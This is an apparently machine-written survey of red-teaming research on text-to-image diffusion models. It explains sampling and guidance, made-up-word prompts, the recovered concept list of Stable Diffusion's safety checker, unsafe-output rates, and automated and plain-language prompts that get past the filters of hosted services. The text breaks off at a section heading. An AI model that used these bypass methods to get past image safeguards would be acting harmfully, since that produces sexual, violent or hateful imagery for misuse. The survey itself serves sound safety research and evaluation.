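# Adversarial prompts, latents and noise seeds in text-to-image diffusion models: hidden symbols and unsafe images

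## How a diffusion model turns a prompt and random noise into an image

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt, and a block of random numbers, called noise. It removes the noise step by step until a picture remains. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, which came out in 2022 with weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that anyone can download. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had more than 10 million users within two months. Other systems, such as Midjourney and DALL·E 3, run on their owners' servers and take prompts over the internet.

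The training images come from the web, and there are too many to screen thoroughly. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* acknowledges adult material in the training data and advises against using the model in products without additional safety mechanisms. Developers have added such mechanisms, and researchers have found ways past many of them. Some of these attacks change the prompt, while others keep the prompt and change the noise, the random-number generator that produces it, or an extra image that guides the composition. An attack's possible effects depend on which part of the pipeline it targets, and most published work uses Stable Diffusion's pipeline.

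### From prompt to pixels

Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* generates a 512 × 512 pixel watercolour painting of an otter. A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents some of its meaning in context. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, where a picture and a fitting caption are close together.

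The second ingredient is the starting noise. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images because working on pixels directly would be slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) noted that an earlier pixel-based model needed about five days on one high-end graphics processor to produce 50,000 samples. They trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a smaller array, called the latent, and the other turns a latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion, the compression divides height and width by 8 and leaves four numbers at each position. A 512 × 512-pixel image therefore has a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, while the image itself has 786,432 red, green and blue values.

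The software begins an image by filling such an array with random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A random-number generator produces the draws from an integer called the seed. The notebook sets the seed to 32, and anyone who runs the same generator with that seed gets the same 16,384 numbers.

At each step, the denoising network receives the current latent, the step number and the token vectors, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The text enters through cross-attention layers. For each position in the developing image, the network computes a query vector and compares it with each token's key vector. The better the match, the more of that token's content is added to that position. After the last step (the notebook uses 30), the autoencoder's decoder converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

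The network learns its task from images to which the developers have added noise on purpose. If $z_0$ is the latent of a training image and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule, falling from 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring the prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, where $c$ is the encoded prompt, as close as possible to the added noise.

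### Why the same noise gives the same picture

Generation runs this process in reverse, and there are several ways to take the steps. The one that matters most for attacks on the noise is DDIM, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced as a faster sampling method. With $e_t$ as shorthand for the network's noise prediction at step $t$, a DDIM step first estimates the clean latent:

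$$\hat z_0 = \left(z_t - e_t\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right) \big/ \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t} .$$

It then puts most of the noise back, at the slightly lower level that belongs to the next step:

$$z_{t-1} = \hat z_0\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}} + e_t\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} .$$

For example, suppose one entry of the latent is 1.0, the network predicts a noise value of 0.5 for it, and $\bar\alpha$ goes from 0.36 to 0.64 (a much bigger jump than a real sampler would take). The estimate of the clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.0, and the new entry is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

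The two formulas contain no randomness. The general method of Song and colleagues has a third term that adds fresh noise at every step, and DDIM sets that term to zero. Each starting noise therefore leads to exactly one finished latent, provided the model, prompt, number of steps, noise schedule and guidance strength are fixed. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases an attack on this property. Repeating a run with the same starting noise, model, prompt and settings produces the same picture, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

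Older samplers add noise at each step, so they can turn the same starting noise into very different pictures. Song and colleagues found that DDIM images made from the same noise kept most of their large features when the number of steps changed. Images made in 20 steps differed from those made in 1,000 mainly in detail. The starting noise therefore carries a lot of information about what the picture will show. DDIM inversion runs the process approximately backwards, from an image to a noise that would produce it. On small test images, the reconstruction error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0001 with 500.

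Someone who can choose the starting noise can therefore use it, as well as the prompt, to choose the picture. Someone who can choose only the seed has less freedom, because the random number generator can produce only a fixed set of noise arrays, which excludes most possible arrays.

### How the prompt and the noise compete

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

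$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}) .$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale, often set to 7.5. If the unconditional prediction for an entry is 0.2 and the conditional one is 0.5, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight $w$ equal to $s - 1$, so here $w$ is 6.5 and the calculation becomes 7.5 × 0.5 − 6.5 × 0.2 = 2.45. The network can make both predictions because its developers removed the text from some training examples, 10% of them in the later versions of Stable Diffusion v1.

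Of the 2.45, only 0.2 comes from the prediction that ignores the prompt. That prediction depends on the current latent and so, through the earlier steps, on the starting noise. The remaining 2.25 is the prompt's amplified contribution. In the DDIM example above, the entry of 1.0 would move to 1.24 under the unconditional prediction, to 1.10 under the conditional one and to 0.19 under the guided one. The values are invented, but they illustrate how strongly guidance can move a latent away from its unconditional path.

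If a model no longer responds to a word, its predictions with and without that word as the prompt are nearly equal. The guidance scale then multiplies a difference close to zero, and the starting noise determines most of what appears. A defence that stops the model from responding to certain words leaves the influence of the noise in place unless the developer deals with it separately.

A higher guidance scale makes the images for one prompt more alike. The earlier method, classifier guidance, pushed each step in the direction that made a separate image classifier more confident of the desired label. Ho and Salimans noted that this could be seen as an adversarial attack on the classifier, which was one of their reasons for developing a method without one.

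### Adversarial examples, from classifiers to generators

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a neural network gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect in image classifiers and gave it its name. They posed a search problem. Given a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, find the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong label:

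$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value within the valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, but a standard optimisation method found good approximations for every sample and network tested. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, classified a set of pictures correctly but labelled every altered version "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

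Random noise does not have this effect. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still left accuracy at 51%, while far fainter adversarial changes brought it to zero, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Adversarial images can also fool networks they were not built for. Examples that Szegedy and colleagues built against one small network made a second network err on 20.3% of them, whereas random noise of larger average size caused no errors in it. Because of this transfer, an attacker can sometimes prepare an attack on a model they can run and use it against one they cannot inspect.

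Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only simple algebra. Much of a neural network behaves almost linearly, which is to say that it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Shift every one of $n$ inputs by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, each in the direction that its weight favours, and the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01 per pixel, the total moves by 10. No single pixel changes visibly. The same reasoning gives a fast recipe for attacks:

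$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right).$$

Here $J$ is the error that training normally reduces, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase it. On handwritten digits, this one-step method raised a good network's error rate to 89.4%. When Goodfellow and colleagues also trained the network on such examples, the rate dropped to 17.9%, although the network remained highly confident in its remaining mistakes. Researchers have since proposed other attacks, defences and rival explanations. The theory is still unsettled, and work on it continues in papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

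Many different pictures can satisfy a prompt for an otter, so someone attacking an image generator has to define success. This is simpler with a classifier, because a photograph of a panda has one correct label and a program can count any other label as an error. Zhang and colleagues divide the literature by how the attacker defines success. Untargeted attacks try to make the picture depart from the prompt, and adding five random characters to the end of the prompt can be enough. Targeted attacks, which account for most of the research, try to produce a particular kind of forbidden picture despite the safeguards.

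The attacker also replaces the exact condition $f(x+r)=l$ with a score, such as the similarity in CLIP's vector space between the generated picture and a reference picture. Scores on the finished image take a lot of computation to optimise, because the calculation has to pass through every denoising step. Comparisons inside CLIP's space take the least. The attacker mostly no longer needs to keep the change small and invisible. A prompt only has to get past whatever reads it, and many optimised prompts are strings of unrelated words. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the attacks, since a grammar detector could catch such prompts.

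### Safeguards and access

Developers can intervene before, during or after generation. A prompt filter, which may be a list of banned words or a trained classifier, refuses some requests. Concept erasure changes the model, usually its weights, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. A safety checker blocks finished images that look unsafe. Stable Diffusion's checker blocks an image if its CLIP embedding is too close to that of any of a set of sensitive concepts.

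| Safeguard | Where it acts | On the attacker's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | On the prompt, before the text encoder | The attacker leaves it out |
| Concept erasure | In the model, during denoising | There is no switch; the attacker needs an input that brings the concept back, or a copy of the model without the erasure |
| Safety checker | On the picture, after the decoder | The attacker leaves it out |

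The last column follows from how the software is organised. In the file list of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the safety checker has its own folder, separate from the text encoder, the denoising network and the decoder, which all work without it. *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion thread for a machine-learning course, mentions that a user can turn the checker off when loading the model, with a warning that doing so in a public service might breach the licence. A filter or checker therefore protects only a service whose operator controls the computer. Erasure is the only one of these safeguards that remains part of the model when its weights are openly released, which explains much of the interest in it and why so many attacks target it.

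Some defences steer denoising away from unwanted concepts during generation, without changing the model's weights. They are part of the sampling code, so anyone who runs that code can delete them as easily as the checker.

An attacker's methods depend on their level of access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights, so they can compute gradients, as in the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and set each of the 16,384 numbers in the starting noise. With black-box access, the attacker can submit prompts but sees only the resulting images or refusals. They must then learn by trial and error, or optimise a prompt on an open model such as Stable Diffusion and hope that it transfers to the service. A black-box attacker may have some influence over the noise if the service accepts a seed from the user, but not if the service picks the seed itself.

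### Measuring success

Studies of these attacks mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden content. For $n$ attempts with requests $p_i$ and resulting images $y_i$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(y_i;\,p_i),$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a classifier, or a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

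The formula is less objective than it looks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that rates from different studies often do not support the comparisons people draw from them. Two studies may use different sets of requests, define "unsafe" differently, or allow different numbers of tries. If each try independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once in about 65% of cases, and either figure could be reported as the attack's success rate. This matters in practice for image generators because each new seed is another try.

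The choice of image classifier can change the measured success rate more than most attacks or defences do. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) applied three classifiers to the images from one set of adversarial prompts. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, gave an average success rate of 51.4%. Q16, which detects inappropriate content more broadly, gave 12.5%, and Stable Diffusion's own safety filter gave 1.5%. At least part of the gap exists because the three tools define their targets differently.

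Part of it can also be plain error. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the concept-erasure study *VisualErase*, observed that NudeNet often flags censored or harmless pictures, so they replaced it with a judge built on LlavaGuard, a vision-language model for safety assessment. *TEA* (2026), another erasure study, also found false positives among the images that NudeNet had counted as successful attacks. It still used NudeNet for its main results so that they could be compared with earlier work, and used LlavaGuard as a second check. False positives matter most when a defence is good. If 2% of the pictures are truly unsafe and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the measured rate is about 7%, and most of the flagged pictures are false positives.

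Judges sometimes agree more closely. For violent images, *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared the scores of GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, with those of Q16 across many models and settings. It found a correlation of 0.943, so the two would rank defences in much the same order. One judge could still report much higher rates than the other, so the correlation is better evidence for comparisons within a study than for the absolute level of risk.

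Human judgement is the usual reference point, but people also disagree. In *RISE* (2026), members of the research team labelled about 1,300 generated images. Their agreement on nudity was between 0.46 and 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On a set of 433 images from DALL·E 3, their agreement was 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate, where judgements depend more on context.

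## Made-up words and the Stable Diffusion safety checker, 2022–2023

Research on getting around the safeguards of image generators began in earnest in 2022, within months of the first widely used models. The early studies were small and done largely by hand, and they tested models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest. Later automated prompt attacks grew out of them, as did part of the case for building protection into the model itself.

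### Gibberish that produced birds

When a user asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a picture with writing in it, the writing often came out as gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) used some of this gibberish as prompts. In their main example, they had asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. One word from the subtitles, used alone, produced pictures of vegetables, and a two-word phrase produced pictures of birds. They suggested that the farmers might be talking about birds that interfered with their vegetables. Text from a picture of two whales talking about food produced pictures of seafood.

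Daras and Dimakis concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have a hidden vocabulary. Their nonsense phrase for birds worked in several artistic styles, though it sometimes produced flying insects instead. A longer phrase seemed to mean bugs, and when they joined the two phrases with the English word "eating", some of the images showed birds eating bugs. They acknowledged that the bug phrase produced bugs in only about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. Some of the gibberish produced random images, and finding a reliable phrase took a lot of experimentation. They still saw a security problem, because a filter that looks for forbidden words would miss a nonsense phrase.

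Within days, Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, objected that most of the results were due to chance. *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests* (Sankaran, 2022) reported that he added "3d render" to the bug phrase and got sea-related pictures, whereas a real word for bugs should have kept its meaning. He also thought that Daras and Dimakis had been lucky with the whales. He made an exception for the bird phrase, which produced birds every time, and Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* quoted his guess that it looked like the Latin name of a species. Daras replied with another example, a word from a picture of two men talking about soccer. The word produced sports in about four images out of ten.

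The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* pointed to selection as a possible explanation. Few people had access to DALL-E 2, and the pictures in circulation had been picked from many outputs. The model also had no way to signal that a prompt made no sense, so any string produced a picture. If one gibberish string in ten gave, by luck, a picture that fit the scene the string came from, someone who tried 20 strings would have an 88% chance of at least one match.

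That kind of luck does not explain why the bird phrase kept producing birds. But repeatability alone is weak evidence of a vocabulary, because the text encoder turns the same string into the same vectors every time. A vocabulary would also require the gibberish in DALL-E 2's pictures to match the pictures' subjects regularly. Daras and Dimakis had only a handful of examples of this, and they interpreted them generously. The farmers in one picture were supposed to be discussing vegetables, yet birds counted as a match. DALL-E 2 did not treat even plain English quite as people do. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) found that the model sometimes used one word for two purposes, such as by showing both meanings of an ambiguous noun in the same picture.

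### Why a string without meaning still leads somewhere

The better explanation of the bird phrase starts with how CLIP's text encoder splits up words. Its tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large collection of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare and invented words break into fragments. The encoder learned a vector for each fragment from the captions containing it, and fragments of scientific bird names appeared mostly in captions for pictures of birds.

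Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, applied this to the phrase Daras and Dimakis had found. Its opening tokens also occur at the start of *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin family names of swifts and weaver birds. He thought this overlap might explain at least part of the effect, and that "hidden vocabulary" could be a misleading name for it. Fragments might also explain why the bug phrase was less reliable. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* suggested that the phrase's pieces may have appeared in the training data with bugs about half the time and with other animals otherwise.

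The Conversation doubted that tokens fully explained the gibberish prompts, partly because removing single letters changed the pictures in very specific ways. This may be a weaker objection than it seems, since removing one letter can change how the tokenizer splits the rest of a word.

The encoder uses the tokens to compute a position for the whole string in the space that CLIP uses for both texts and pictures. Every string gets a position, including strings that nobody has written before. Daras and Dimakis had conjectured that their phrases were adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, so that the bird phrase would lie close to the word "bird" in this space. Shared fragments could be one reason for this closeness.

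Text embeddings that lie between two familiar concepts can also produce pictures of both. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) computed points between the text embeddings of pairs of common nouns and had Stable Diffusion generate ten pictures from each point. At the midpoint, 62% of the noun pairs gave at least two pictures that showed both concepts, such as a calf in a cave. When one noun made up 90% of the mixture, the share was between 14% and 26%. A made-up word whose fragments are associated with several concepts could plausibly produce a blend in the same way, but this evidence is indirect because the study used computed points instead of typed words.

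CLIP's embedding space also represents the spelling of text that appears inside a picture. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) reports a test with 20,000 random letter strings that CLIP had most likely never encountered in natural images. CLIP could often match a picture of a string with the same string as text. The gibberish in a picture could therefore conceivably be linked to the picture's subject, but the experiment did not test for such a link.

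### Invented words made from pieces of real ones

Millière also applied the point about fragments by joining pieces of words for the same thing from several European languages into a new word that looked like nonsense. DALL-E 2 usually produced the intended subject, such as a rabbit, a cliff or a firefighter. The pieces did not have to match the tokenizer's divisions. He also had some success with invented words that resembled a type of word but contained no piece of any particular one. Mock-Latin species names produced images of plants and animals, and invented place names produced images of villages that looked German or Italian. He considered this approach less useful to an attacker because it could set a general theme but rarely a specific subject.

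Some of the invented words also worked on DALL-E mini, a smaller open model that does not use diffusion and splits words differently, but others failed. A word that produced birds in DALL-E 2 produced houses in DALL-E mini, and one meant to produce butterflies produced mushrooms. Millière suspected that larger models, with more languages in their training data, would be more vulnerable, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

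He presented sample pictures as evidence but gave no success rates. The examples in his paper are harmless, although the 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes the results as malicious images. It was reasonable to infer that the same trick would produce forbidden pictures, but the paper did not demonstrate it. He proposed several defences, including better curation of training data and a classifier for finished images. A service could also find the words closest to a finished picture in CLIP's space and check them against its list of banned words. His most drastic proposal was to refuse every prompt containing a word that is missing from a large multilingual dictionary. This would stop invented words altogether, but it would also block many proper names and typing errors.

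Fraser (2026) later ran a controlled test of made-up words in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Fraser built 200 words from English sound clusters that tend to go with certain meanings, such as *sn-* in *snout* and *sniff*, and compared them with 100 pronounceable random strings and 50 strings of consonants. Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 16 pictures for each. For each word, Fraser measured the share of pictures whose closest match, among all 5,664 in the experiment, came from the same word.

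| Type of word | Number of words | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| Known words and names | 4 | 0.672 |
| Words built from meaningful sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 |
| Random but pronounceable strings | 100 | 0.209 |
| Strings of consonants | 50 | 0.141 |

If the closest matches were random, the share would be about 0.003. Even strings of consonants therefore produced images with a distinctive look far more often than by chance, as expected if every string has a fixed position in CLIP's space.

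Fraser attributes the constructed words' higher score to their sounds, but fragments of real words may explain much of it. Of the seven constructed words with a perfect score, Fraser disqualified four because they contained or resembled real words or names, and two of the remaining three contain "broom" and "crash". Fraser checked only the words with perfect scores, so other constructed words that contain or resemble real ones may also have raised the average. Two of the random strings also turned out to be real, one of them the name of the milkmaids in stories about the Hindu god Krishna.

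According to Zhang and colleagues, Millière's made-up words began a line of prompt attacks that later researchers automated because inventing each word by hand takes too long. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated his idea in *MacPrompt* and reported success rates of up to 92%, even against models with concept erasure.

### How the first safety checker works

Millière suggested a classifier for finished images. Stable Diffusion's public release in August 2022 already included something similar, a safety checker that replaces unsafe pictures with black ones. The developers published its code but did not document it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out its design from the code.

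The checker runs the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder, which turns it into a vector $v$ of 768 numbers. It holds 17 stored vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, each the CLIP text embedding of a word or short phrase for a sensitive concept. For each one it computes the cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction, and blocks the picture if any similarity is above that concept's threshold $\tau_i$:

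$$\frac{v\cdot c_i}{\|v\|\,\|c_i\|} > \tau_i - a \quad\text{for at least one } i .$$

The adjustment $a$ is normally 0. Before the main comparison, the checker compares the picture with three "special care" vectors. If the picture is close enough to any of them, $a$ becomes 0.01, which lowers all 17 thresholds and makes the checker stricter.

In an invented example with three numbers per vector, a picture has the vector $v = (2, 4, 9)$, whose length is about 10.05, and the checker has one sensitive concept, $c = (1, 0, 0)$, with a threshold of 0.20. The similarity is 2 / 10.05 = 0.199, so the picture passes. Suppose the checker also has a special-care concept, $(0, 1, 0)$, with a threshold of 0.30. Its similarity to the picture is 4 / 10.05 = 0.398, which is above 0.30, so the threshold for the sensitive concept drops to 0.19 and the checker blocks the same picture.

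The thresholds are a matter of judgement. According to a comment in the code, which Boykis (2022) reproduced, a larger adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless images. Boykis concluded that content safety still depended heavily on human judgement, however advanced the model.

### What the checker covered

The developers had published the 17 vectors without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary attack, a technique for guessing passwords. They ran a long list of candidate words through the same CLIP encoder and compared the results with the published vectors. They found exact matches for 15 of the 17 and near matches for the other two. The computation took about a minute on a graphics processor that is cheap to rent.

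All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sexual content, and the three special-care concepts referred to children. The list had no entries for violence, gore or hate symbols, and the lack of hate symbols also matters when someone hides one in an ordinary scene. Rando and colleagues confirmed that violent pictures passed. The checker also missed some sexual content and blocked some harmless pictures. It rejected 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the blocked concepts. A filter based on similarity thresholds inherits such associations from its underlying model.

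The developers explained that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accepted the motive but thought the secrecy did more harm than good. A company that built an application on Stable Diffusion could not tell from the documentation that violent pictures would pass the checker, so it had no reason to add a filter for them. The secrecy also gave little protection, since a short search revealed the words.

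Rando and colleagues drew their recommendations from computer security, which has a long-standing principle that a system should stay safe even when its design is public. They recommended that developers document their filters, keep a public list of known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones. They also favoured staged releases. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had announced a controlled release for researchers but made the model public only 12 days later. The safety checker was added to the code three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues expected careful selection of training images to prevent more misuse than any output filter.

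### How often the models produced unsafe pictures

In *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), Qu, Shen and colleagues measured how often open models produce unsafe pictures when a user asks for them directly, without invented words or other tricks. They tested Stable Diffusion, its predecessor Latent Diffusion, DALL-E mini and an open replica of DALL-E 2. Each model made three pictures for each of 1,434 prompts, for a total of 17,208.

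| Prompt set | Prompts | Unsafe pictures, average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts from the message board 4chan | 500 | 15.83% |
| Prompts from Lexica, a gallery of Stable Diffusion images, found with unsafe keywords | 404 | 27.72% |
| One sentence template, filled with 30 unsafe phrases | 30 | 50.56% |
| Harmless captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs | 500 | 0.50% |

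The averages for the three harmful prompt sets ranged from 15.83% to 50.56%. Individual models varied more, from 7.67% for the DALL-E 2 replica on the 4chan posts to 76.67% for DALL-E mini on the template. The highest average comes from only 30 prompts. The overall figure of 14.56%, highlighted in the abstract, depends on the mix of prompt sets, and a larger proportion of harmless captions would have lowered it.

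Qu and colleagues counted five kinds of picture as unsafe: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. The political category was the largest for Stable Diffusion, so a narrower definition would give lower rates. They trained their own classifier on pictures they had labelled, and it matched their labels on 90% of the test images, against 75% for Stable Diffusion's checker. The checker was at a disadvantage because it looks for only one of the five categories. The 0.50% for harmless captions was 30 pictures out of 6,000. Qu and colleagues looked at these flagged pictures and found that some of them, but not all, were truly unsafe, so the real rate may be lower.

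They traced the problem to the training data and estimated that 3.46% to 5.80% of the images were unsafe by their definition. Models can hardly avoid learning from such images, but the percentages did not predict which model would have the worst output. DALL-E mini had the smallest share of hateful training images but produced the most hateful pictures.

None of the simple remedies was enough. Removing every prompt that contained one of 66 keywords reduced the share of unsafe images from 14.56% to 9.34%. This may overstate how well keyword filters work, because Qu and colleagues had used the same keywords to find the Lexica prompts. They also tested whether Stable Diffusion could combine either of two well-known hateful memes with a chosen person or group. After fine-tuning on a few examples of a meme, it succeeded in 24% of the pictures they checked, and their classifier flagged only 44%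 of the successful ones.

### Filters for open models since then

Protections for open models now also cover the stages of generation before the image is finished. Some methods steer denoising. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023), for example, introduced one that uses what the model has already learned about inappropriate content, so it needs no outside classifier or further training. Ye and colleagues (2026) list several kinds of text filter for Stable Diffusion, including one that examines the prompt's internal representation. Image filters remain in use, alongside a growing number of concept-erasure methods.

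## Prompts that pass the filters of deployed image services

A hosted image service runs its safeguards on its own servers, so users cannot remove them as they could with an open model. An attacker has to find a prompt that passes the filters and still produces a forbidden image. Since the work on invented words in 2022, researchers have automated this search and also found that ordinary sentences often succeed without it. Published success rates range from below 10% to above 85%, depending on the safeguards and how each study defines success.

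### One prompt, two models

*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a common type of prompt filter that works much like the 2022 safety checker, but compares the prompt, rather than the finished picture, with stored unsafe examples. Other filters use a language model to assess the whole text. If the prompt passes, the generator's own text encoder, usually a different network from the one in the filter, processes it from scratch.

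Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy. The filter sorts texts into safe and unsafe, while the generator's encoder represents what the picture should show. The two typically split the text differently and place it in different vector spaces, so a change of wording can affect one far more than the other. Let $A_F(x,c)$ stand for how recognisable a concept $c$ in the prompt $x$ is to the filter, and $A_G(x,c)$ for how recognisable it is to the generator. The attacker wants an altered prompt $x'$ with

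$$A_F(x',c) \ll A_F(x,c), \qquad A_G(x',c) \approx A_G(x,c).$$

These two quantities can't be observed directly, so Li and colleagues estimated them with public filters and CLIP. They prepared their prompts without querying the systems under attack, which combined two prompt filters with three versions of Stable Diffusion and did not check the finished pictures. The test used 150 unsafe requests, 120 of them for adult content. On average, 62.3% of the altered prompts passed the filter. With four pictures per prompt, at least one was unsafe in 29.2% of cases according to the classifier Qu and colleagues trained in 2023, and in 33.3% according to Q16. About half of the prompts that passed the filter therefore produced nothing unsafe, presumably because the new wording weakened the concept for the generator too.

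The gap between passing moderation and producing an unsafe picture was wider on GPT-image-2, a hosted OpenAI model. There, 93.3% of the prompts passed, but only 26.7% or 40.0% produced an unsafe picture, depending on the judge. Prompts from an older attack passed every time, but with one picture generated per prompt, the first classifier found none unsafe. The pass rate also depended on the type of filter. A small text classifier let through 75.3% of the altered prompts, while ShieldGemma, a filter built on a language model, let through 49.3%.

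A filter can also miss prompts because of gaps in its cultural coverage. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested culture-specific prompts on five open generators with a prompt filter and an image filter. On average, 96.3% passed both. About 88% of the control prompts also passed, so the filters missed most prompts even without the cultural element, which added roughly eight percentage points. These are pass rates, which can be much higher than success rates, as the GPT-image-2 results show.

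### Automated search

SneakyPrompt (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first automated attacks on systems whose weights the attacker cannot see. It changes words in a prompt, checks how the system responds, and uses reinforcement learning (trial and error that rewards successful choices) to pick the next change. The repeated queries cost money, and an operator who monitors the traffic may notice them. Later methods avoid much of this cost and risk of detection by preparing prompts on public models, as Li and colleagues did, or by having a language model rewrite the request.

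Many of these attacks targeted a single safeguard, but services often use several. If three independent safeguards each let through 30% of attempts, only 2.7% get past all three. More get through if the safeguards share weaknesses, and *Transstratal Adversarial Attack* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits these. A language model generates prompts intended to get past the prompt filter, the concept erasure and the image filter together. A genetic search then improves them over several rounds, using only the system's outputs. The average success rate was 85.6% across 14 models, including Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney, and 17 safety modules.

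Xie and colleagues report that their attack beat the best earlier methods by 73.5%. If this means percentage points, the earlier methods succeeded about 12% of the time, so stacked safeguards had worked fairly well against attacks not designed for them. The average covers many combinations of models and modules, so it does not measure the risk on any one service.

### Requests in ordinary language

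Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, tested attacks written in ordinary sentences, which take less technical skill than automated attacks. Each of their five kinds of prompt placed an unsafe subject in a harmless-seeming context, and they made 150 attempts of each kind on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. Success rates ranged from 49.3% to 74.0% and averaged about 60%. The rates for the four systems were between 58% and 63%, and the same kind of prompt worked best on all of them. Since the systems come from different companies, this suggests that their filters share a weakness.

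The exact figures are less reliable than the general finding. Four of the 20 rates do not give a whole number of successes in 150 attempts (63%, for example, would be 94.5 successes). In a separate comparison on Stable Diffusion, the printed average for one kind of prompt is 35.5%, but the three rates used to calculate it average 45.5%. The highest rate in the abstract, 74.47%, comes from this comparison and counts a prompt as successful if one of four pictures is successful.

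Mustafa and colleagues judged success with existing safety checkers and their own inspection, which they acknowledge may not match the services' policies or human judgement. This matters most for borderline pictures. A service may allow some artistic or medical images that a nudity classifier would flag, so some counted successes may not be filter failures. Even if a third of them were permitted pictures, the average success rate would still be about 40%, without any optimisation of the prompts. In the comparison on Stable Diffusion, the best kind of ordinary prompt averaged about 72%, against 87% for the strongest optimised attack.

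### Safe concepts that are unsafe together

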